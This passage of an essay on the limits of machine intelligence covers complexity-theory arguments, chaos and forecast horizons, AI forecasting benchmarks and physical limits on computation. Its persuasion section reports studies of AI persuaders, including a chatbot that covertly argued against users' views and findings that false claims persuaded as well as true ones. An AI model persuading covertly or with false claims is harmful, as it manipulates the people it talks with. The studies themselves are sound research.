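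NP-hardness is thus a poor guide to what machines will manage in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with three artificial neurons is NP-complete if the aim is to find settings that fit the data perfectly whenever such settings exist. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections. They accept a close fit, and they use larger networks than the data requires, which makes good settings easier to find.

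### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply complexity theory to general intelligence. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce it in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia's task, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program of limited size that does something a person might do in the same situation. The program only has to succeed slightly more often than chance, and the learning method only has to find such a program occasionally. The proof runs as follows:

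1. Consider a different problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance". We get samples of a string of bits x paired with a single bit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. We have to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, although the two cases could hardly be more different.
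3. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
4. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

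Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They say such systems will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations, however much the systems improve. Building separate models of language, perception and reasoning would not help, because nobody could combine them quickly enough.

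In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in step 3. The samples in that step can come from almost any process a computer can run quickly, including a cipher. Human behaviour is much more specific. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. The theorem shows only that no fast method learns *everything*, which computer scientists already knew.

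Neural networks have successfully labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images, since 2012. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with these labels. The proof still works, and seems to show that no program could learn to label the photographs. It would even seem to show that a program can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can follow almost any set of rules with pen and paper, including those of a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories, so they write down intermediate steps, and data that included those steps would be much easier to learn from. If the data left out the steps or the secret key, learning might be impossible, but only because someone had removed the information that mattered. A proper proof would also have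 to define human-like behaviour mathematically and cover every inductive bias that an engineer might build in.

This reply is convincing, and the performance of language models supports it. They are trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that guessed correctly one time in a hundred would be 500 times better than chance, and real models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and that success on today's texts proves nothing about that growth. But they would then need evidence that human behaviour gets harder to learn at the rate their theorem describes, and the proof provides none. Children also learn to behave like people from a modest number of examples, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases, and if brains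 are computable, a program could have them too.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that engineers will find the right biases, so van Rooij and colleagues are right that human-level AI is not a mathematical certainty.

### Why intractability need not keep machines near the human level

A looser argument from complexity accepts that machines will match people but denies that they can get far ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets it out roughly like this:

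1. Most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the most intelligent machine will solve only slightly larger ones than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Branwen rejects nearly every step. Step 1 relies on worst cases and exact answers, which real tasks seldom involve. Machines can also change the task. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor without anyone first solving the general problem of vision. Step 3 leaves out factors that complexity classes don't capture, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can differ by many orders of magnitude. Branwen quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots would not have to solve every NP problem to defeat humanity, but would only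 need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people.

Step 4 is also doubtful, because small advantages can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo's rating implied a 94% chance of beating Magnus Carlsen at his peak in a single game, ignoring draws, and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Hutter similarly suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in intelligence could determine which survive. Step 5 overlooks that advantages compound. Also, a billion copies of a machine that is no better than a person at any single task could still transform the economy.

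The writer Ramez Naam applied the complexity argument to machines that design machines. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a successful AI could probably get more.

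Branwen's best evidence that diminishing returns still allow large effects comes from animals. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's. It is hard to argue that people are 113 times as good as cats at any basic skill, yet only people have been to the Moon.

These replies show that complexity theory sets no limit near the human level, but they don't show that machines will go far beyond it. Some tasks get harder so fast as they grow that extra intelligence and computing power add little. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, where progress has continued but slowly. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, and another team factored an 829-bit one in 2020.

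Both teams used the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers. It takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^⅓ × (ln ln N)^⅔)

steps to factor a large number N. This grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential in the number of bits. By this formula, 829 bits take about 37,000 times as much work as 512. Faster processors, more of them and better software were enough to close that gap, although the known complexity of factoring stayed the same. A 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and standards bodies no longer approve keys of that size.

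Factoring the 2,048-bit keys now in common use would take about 230 billion times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number. A thousand times the work of the 2020 factoring would be enough only for about 1,090 bits. But the formula describes only the best published algorithm. Nobody has proved that factoring needs anything like this many steps, so a person or a machine could still find a much faster method.

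## How far can events and people be predicted?

A forecast can fail even when the calculation is easy, because nobody knows the starting point precisely enough. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 is multiplied by ten each day and everything before the decimal point is dropped, so that 0.314159… becomes 0.14159… and then 0.4159…. This process is computable, because a program given enough digits of the first number can work out the number on any later day to any accuracy. But each day removes one digit, so after six days, someone who measured the first number to six decimal places has no idea whether the current number is near 0 or near 1.

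So much of the future could be unpredictable even if the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is true. The thesis is about simulating a system from a given starting state, and it doesn't promise that anyone can find out what that state is. (Computational irreducibility is a separate obstacle, since it slows down even a forecaster who knows the starting state exactly.)

### The forecast horizon

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two almost identical starting states usually move apart exponentially. This is the central feature of chaos. Suppose that our measurement of the starting state has an error ε, and that the error grows at a rate λ, so after a time t it is about εe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast stops being useful at the time T when εe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

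T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend the horizon only a little. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a million times better add ln(10⁶)/λ ≈ 40 days, because a million is about 20 doublings. Adding another 40 days takes another millionfold improvement. A more intelligent forecaster might reduce ε by inventing better instruments, but not λ, which is a property of the system.

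The horizon can still be very long if λ is small. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 million kilometres, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the solar system is chaotic.

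Averages can often be predicted further ahead than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2050, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

The formula sets no final limit, since good enough measurements would give any horizon we like. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less forgiving. Air contains eddies of every size, from weather systems a thousand kilometres across down to small gusts, and the small ones change much faster. His argument runs roughly as follows:

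1. An error in the smallest eddies ruins the forecast for those eddies very quickly.
2. They disturb eddies twice their size, which takes a little longer because larger eddies turn more slowly.
3. The error continues to spread upwards until it reaches whole weather systems.
4. Better measurements make the error start in smaller eddies. But each extra step down adds less time than the one before, so the total time stays finite.

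In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large takes about 0.63 times as long to turn. If errors take five days to ruin the forecast for the largest eddies, the longest possible horizon is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

If the largest eddies were 1,000 kilometres across and instruments already measured every eddy larger than a kilometre perfectly, also measuring all the smaller ones would extend the forecast by only about three hours.

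This is a simplified model, not a proof. The largest movements of the atmosphere don't follow the 0.63 rule, and viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, the original formula applies again and the horizon can grow without limit, but so slowly that another millionfold improvement would add less than a minute. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues got a similar answer from detailed simulations of the real atmosphere. They found that the limit for predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics is about two weeks, and that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts by at most five days.

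### What AI has added to weather forecasts

For decades, supercomputers forecast the weather by solving the equations of physics, and useful forecasts reached about one day further ahead each decade. AI models instead learn from about 40 years of weather records. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast made a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. A later model, GenCast, makes many forecasts to show the range of possible weather up to 15 days ahead. It beat the European Centre's equivalent system on 97% of measures.

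The European Centre began running its own AI model in regular service in February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA followed in December. NOAA's early tests suggested that its AI system's forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the physics-based equivalent. So by 2026 AI had added about a day to practical forecasts, a gain that normally takes a decade. The AI models use a tiny fraction of the computation, but their forecasts are still well within Lorenz's limit.

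One result hints that the limit might be further away. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have made GraphCast's forecasts most accurate. The changes kept its forecasts useful for more than 30 days. But they found the changes by looking at the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do, and some of the changes may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, a flaw that would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

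### Is there room above human forecasters?

No known equations describe elections and wars, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they can be predicted. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Machines can far outperform people at chess because people play it so imperfectly. But according to a summary of the essay in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which limits how far machines can outperform people.

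A commenter on the newsletter AI Snake Oil argues that people change their plans when they notice attempts to thwart them, which makes them harder for a machine to predict or persuade. This is true, but human forecasters face the same difficulty.

We can state the claim about irreducible error more exactly with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Let q be the best probability that anyone could give with the available information. A forecaster who says p instead will score, on average,

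q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Better reasoning can remove only the second term. If q is 80% and the forecaster says 60%, the average score is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and a perfect reasoner with the same information would still score 0.16. New information usually moves q closer to 0 or 1, which reduces the first term, so that term is irreducible only for a forecaster whose information stays the same.

Nobody can observe q for a single election, but a related calculation works for large sets of forecasts. In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this method to AI forecasters. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Reliability is a penalty for probabilities that don't match the actual frequencies, and resolution is a credit for telling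 likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on 30% of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the score of someone who says 30% every day. A forecaster who correctly divides the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with a 10% chance, scores 0.17. The method measures how much resolution a forecaster has achieved, but not how much is possible.

Some of the error in individual judgement is removable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a method in which clinicians make many predictions and a researcher fits a simple equation to each clinician's judgements, not to the outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, because it applies the clinician's approach without the day-to-day inconsistency. Averaging a team's forecasts also removes much of this error, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible for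 teams.

### AI against expert forecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with AI systems. In April 2026, their median forecast scored 70.9 points and the best AI system scored 67.9, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). By July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute, which runs the benchmark, had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November.

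Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that some AI systems may just copy prediction markets, since one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. This matters because the prices are hard to beat. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten them.

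Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus provide a fairer test, because ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, which can't see their answers. Metaculus combines the ten best AI systems into one team and the professionals into another. For yes-or-no questions, its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

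| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The AI team has almost caught up with the professionals, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. In its spring analysis, Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team often won by larger margins. The AI team did better on questions with numerical answers and worse on multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

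The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. It is less clear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

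Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has matched trained teams without clearly beating them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be, which is premature for forecasting. But a tie doesn't show that the two teams are near the limit of what can be predicted, since they may read the same news and make the same mistakes. If people are near that limit, the AI team's score should stay close to zero in future seasons. A score well above zero would mean that people had more room to improve than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

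Even market prices seem to contain some error that better forecasting could remove. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on the day before the election, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Good Judgment calculated these scores in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) before Alaska had a result, but the superforecasters have the better average whoever won there. This is weak evidence, though, because a single national swing can affect all 16 races at once.

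### Persuasion

The limit for persuasion is harder to identify, but people turned out to be well short of what machines could do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses.

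The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching didn't close the gap, even though 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated individual results for 275 people, and none of them did better than AI on average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People can't type any faster in a real conversation, so these limits removed an advantage the AI would normally have. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and false claims were about as effective as true ones.

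In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised donations by an average of 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly defend their still untested prediction by saying that it was about persuading people to act *against their own interests*. Their essay had already dismissed tests in which people only state an opinion or give a small bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. But their broader reason for the prediction still fails, because trained people are clearly not near the limit of persuasion in ordinary text conversation.

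Most of the effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the change in opinion from talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people made a new decision about donating after about four and a half months, there was no detectable increase in donations.

All these conversations took place because researchers paid people to have them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for several months. After four weeks, some voters' version began to argue against their view of a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.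 A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards.

The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw it raised, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic topics. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. People whose earlier conversations offered more opportunities received more than twice as many of these arguments, but their views didn't change any more than other people's. Users of the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

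These results don't set an upper limit on covert persuasion, because a company could train a chatbot to persuade or make it push harder. They do show that success in a paid conversation is weak evidence of influence on a whole population, which also depends on how often people have such conversations.

### Influence without prediction

A machine could have large effects on the world without being able to predict it far ahead. Suppose again that errors double every two days. Forecasting the system a year ahead would then require a starting measurement about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate as the forecast. But a machine that could measure the system every day and push it back on course would only need to know what each push will do over the next day, when an error grows by about 41%. A thermostat works this way, keeping a house warm all winter without a weather forecast.

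Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes eventually have large effects. In the 1980s NASA redirected ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in space for another purpose, to a comet. It had little fuel, so engineers used small engine burns and five passes close to the Moon. This worked because they could calculate the effect of each burn. Nobody can steer the weather like this, because nobody can measure the air precisely enough or push it hard enough in the right places.

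People and institutions can also make events happen instead of forecasting them. Good Judgment reports that in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut in US interest rates at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve didn't need a forecast because it set the rate. If an election is so close that no forecaster can do better than a coin toss, anyone who gets 1% of voters to switch sides changes the margin by two percentage points and may decide the result.

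This fits another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that the important question about AI is how much power it gives, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and not how intelligent it is. They add that people with AI tools gain power too. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so a system can't remove them just by improving its own design. A machine that forecasts no better than a good human team could have a great deal of influence if people let it trade shares, run a power grid or talk to millions of voters, but it would have little if it could only give advice.

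## How much computation can the universe supply?

Computers are physical objects, so physics limits how little energy they can use, how fast they can work and how much they can store. Solomonoff's argument that machines would become infinitely fast within eight years assumed no such limits, but physicists have calculated a value for each.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. The argument runs as follows:

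1. Before the erasure, a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it always holds a 0.
2. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference between the 0 and the 1 must survive somewhere.
3. If it isn't elsewhere in the memory, it must be in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
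4. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At about room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that today's computers use about a billion times more.

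Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, or an average of 55 billion watts. At Landauer's limit it would pay for

5.5 × 10¹⁰ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2 × 10³¹

bit erasures a second.

Ordinary chips may never reach Landauer's minimum. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested the kind of cell that makes up most computer memory, which stores a bit as electric charge. They erased a version sensitive enough to count single electrons about 2,000 times, slowly enough that speed could not explain any wasted heat. It still gave off more heat than the minimum, and erasure became less efficient as they made it more reliable.

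A memory can reach the minimum only if it has two resting states, like a ball that can sit in either of two valleys. A DRAM cell has only one valley, and a closed transistor holds the charge partway up the slope. When the transistor opens, the charge runs downhill and loses its energy as heat. Shimizu and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

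### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, loses none. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, and a second pass through the gate restores the original inputs.

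Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps. It runs the program while keeping its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards to clear the intermediate results. In principle, the energy wasted can then be as close to zero as one likes, but the machine needs extra memory and steps, and it has to run slowly to keep the waste low.

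Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that real machines would still lose energy, for example when they reset their memory. Correcting an error also erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into a single right one, so a reversible computer loses at least Landauer's minimum energy for each error it corrects. Reversible computing could therefore reduce energy use far below 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, but not to zero.

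Quantum computers also use reversible operations, except for measurement and error correction. Their speed-ups come from taking fewer steps. But for a search with no structure to exploit, Lov Grover's 1996 method reduces N steps only to about √N, so a search through 10³⁰⁰ possible protein shapes would still take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

### How fast can a kilogram compute?

To compute, a machine has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that this takes a time of at least πħ/2E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The proof is short:

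1. A quantum state is a combination of energies Eₙ with weights pₙ that add up to 1. Take the lowest possible energy as zero.
2. The overlap between the state now and the state at time t has two parts, Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). The two states are fully distinguishable only if both parts are zero.
3. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Set x = Eₙt/ħ and average over all the energies.
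4. If both parts of the overlap are zero, this leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

A system that flips between two states can reach this speed. A long computation passes through many different states and can go only half as fast, so each joule allows at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the theorem to a one-kilogram laptop that devotes all of its mass-energy, E = mc², to computing. Its top speed is

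2mc²/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

operations a second. Parallel processing doesn't raise the total, because each of N processors gets only 1/N of the energy and runs N times more slowly. Quantum computers obey the same limit. Some quantum gates already reach it, if we count only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit.

Such a laptop would be impractical because its contents would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus could perform perhaps 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is a more useful upper limit for engineers.

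### How much can it store?

Jacob Bekenstein found the corresponding limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Bekenstein got there by thinking about black holes, whose entropy depends on their surface area. If an object could hold more information than this, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* treats the bound as the memory counterpart of its limit on relativistic speed-ups.

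The Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in one litre is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole can reach it, and Lloyd's plasma laptop would store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. For a human brain the bound is about 2 × 10⁴² bits, far more than anyone thinks a brain uses. If the bound is right, an object of limited size and energy can hold only a finite number of bits, so it cannot store the endless digits of a real number that encodes the halting problem.

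It also means that nobody can build a true universal Turing machine, which needs an unlimited tape. *The universe as quantum computer* (2013) leaves open whether the universe could supply one, but regards the limit as a minor problem because universal computation can be defined for machines with limited memory.

### Everything the universe could have computed

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended these limits to everything within the cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. If the universe has age t and density ρ, that region contains an energy of roughly ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations a second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

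ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The universe's matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity might raise this to 10¹²⁰, but nobody can be sure without a quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate for all the computers built by 2001 was about 10³¹ operations.

The largest AI training runs use somewhere around 10²⁶ operations. Getting from there to 10¹²⁰ takes

log₂(10¹²⁰/10²⁶) = 94 × log₂ 10 ≈ 312

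doublings. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, because each arithmetic operation in a training run involves thousands of the elementary steps that Lloyd counts. Correcting for that would remove only a dozen or so doublings. At one doubling a year, a training run would need as many operations as the whole history of the universe allows in about three centuries.

### What is left for the future

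Lloyd's total covers the past. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that an endless future could allow endless computation. The energy a computation needs falls with the temperature, so a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool and think ever more slowly, using less energy for each thought. If every thought used half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would together use only twice as much as the first.

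But astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), worked out what that does to the supply of computation:

1. Distant galaxies will eventually recede faster than light can cross the growing gap, so a civilisation can only ever reach a limited region.
2. Suppose it sends out machines at almost the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam the energy home. Only machines that stop within half the distance to the horizon can get a signal back. That leaves an eighth of the volume.
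3. The expansion stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation collects about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in all.
4. The horizon itself gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and cooling a computer below that temperature would use energy continuously. Dyson's savings therefore come to an end.
5. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

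Leaving the computers where the matter is and sending home only the answers would yield about a sixth as much computation, because each computer soon loses contact with home. Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilisation can sustain Moore's law for more than 600 years.

The calculation assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Survey results in 2024 and 2025 gave tentative evidence that it may be weakening, and if it eventually disappeared, the limit might too. Reversible computing might also avoid the limit, which counts only operations that dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. But if dark energy is constant, the reachable region can hold only about 10¹²² bits, so even a computer that ran forever would eventually start repeating itself.

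### Simulating the Earth from the inside

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used the same physics to ask whether a computer in a universe like ours could simulate that universe, or even one planet. Vazza takes the Bekenstein bound as the amount of information to store, and charges Landauer's price for each bit at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of empty space:

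| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy to store them | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | The universe contains about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules |
| Earth, in full detail | 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | Turning over 100,000 Suns entirely into energy |
| Earth, at the coarsest resolution that fits experiments | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | What the Sun gives off in two minutes |

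The detailed simulations would need roughly the same energy again for every time step.

The coarse version has a different problem. Neutrinos with extremely high energies pass right through the Earth, and Vazza argues that a simulation has to be fine enough to represent them. That means time steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. A black hole is the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, and one just big enough to store the data would take between about a million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives 14 million years for the faster case, but the number of seconds in the paper comes to about 1.3 million years.)

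The estimates for full detail are probably much too high. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information a region could hold, not how much the Earth contains. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and a few bits for each gives around 10⁵¹ bits. A simulation also wouldn't have to erase every bit at every step, since the basic laws of physics are reversible. Vazza acknowledges that reversible computing is possible, but replies that error correction still requires erasure.

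A simpler argument shows that no computer inside the universe could simulate all of it exactly. By Lloyd's count, an exact simulation needs at least as many bits and operations as the universe has. A computer that is only part of the universe has fewer, and it would also have to simulate itself. This argument applies to quantum computers too, and it doesn't depend on the resources each bit requires.

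Defenders of the idea that we live in a simulation say that Vazza has refuted a claim nobody made. Simulism makes this argument in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which accompanies a commentary that Edge and Brown (2026) published under the same title as Vazza's paper. It points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called a complete simulation "obviously infeasible" in 2003. Bostrom's simulators would fill in details only where someone looked, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. Vazza thinks the computation required would grow quickly once the simulated people did physics experiments. Simulism fairly calls this an assertion rather than an argument, since Vazza doesn't calculate how much computation the experiments would require. Vazza also accepts that the paper's calculations don't apply to simulators in a universe with different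 physical constants.

For machine intelligence, the important question in this dispute is how much detail a useful model needs. Weather models make forecasts without tracking individual air molecules, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. If exact simulation is impossible, that would limit machines only if intelligence required exact simulation, and human intelligence doesn't.

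### How much does a brain compute?

The usual estimate of the brain's computing speed starts with the connections between neurons. Each neuron has thousands, for a total of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. If each connection carries about one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes between one and 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The estimates that Hutter collected are within this range.

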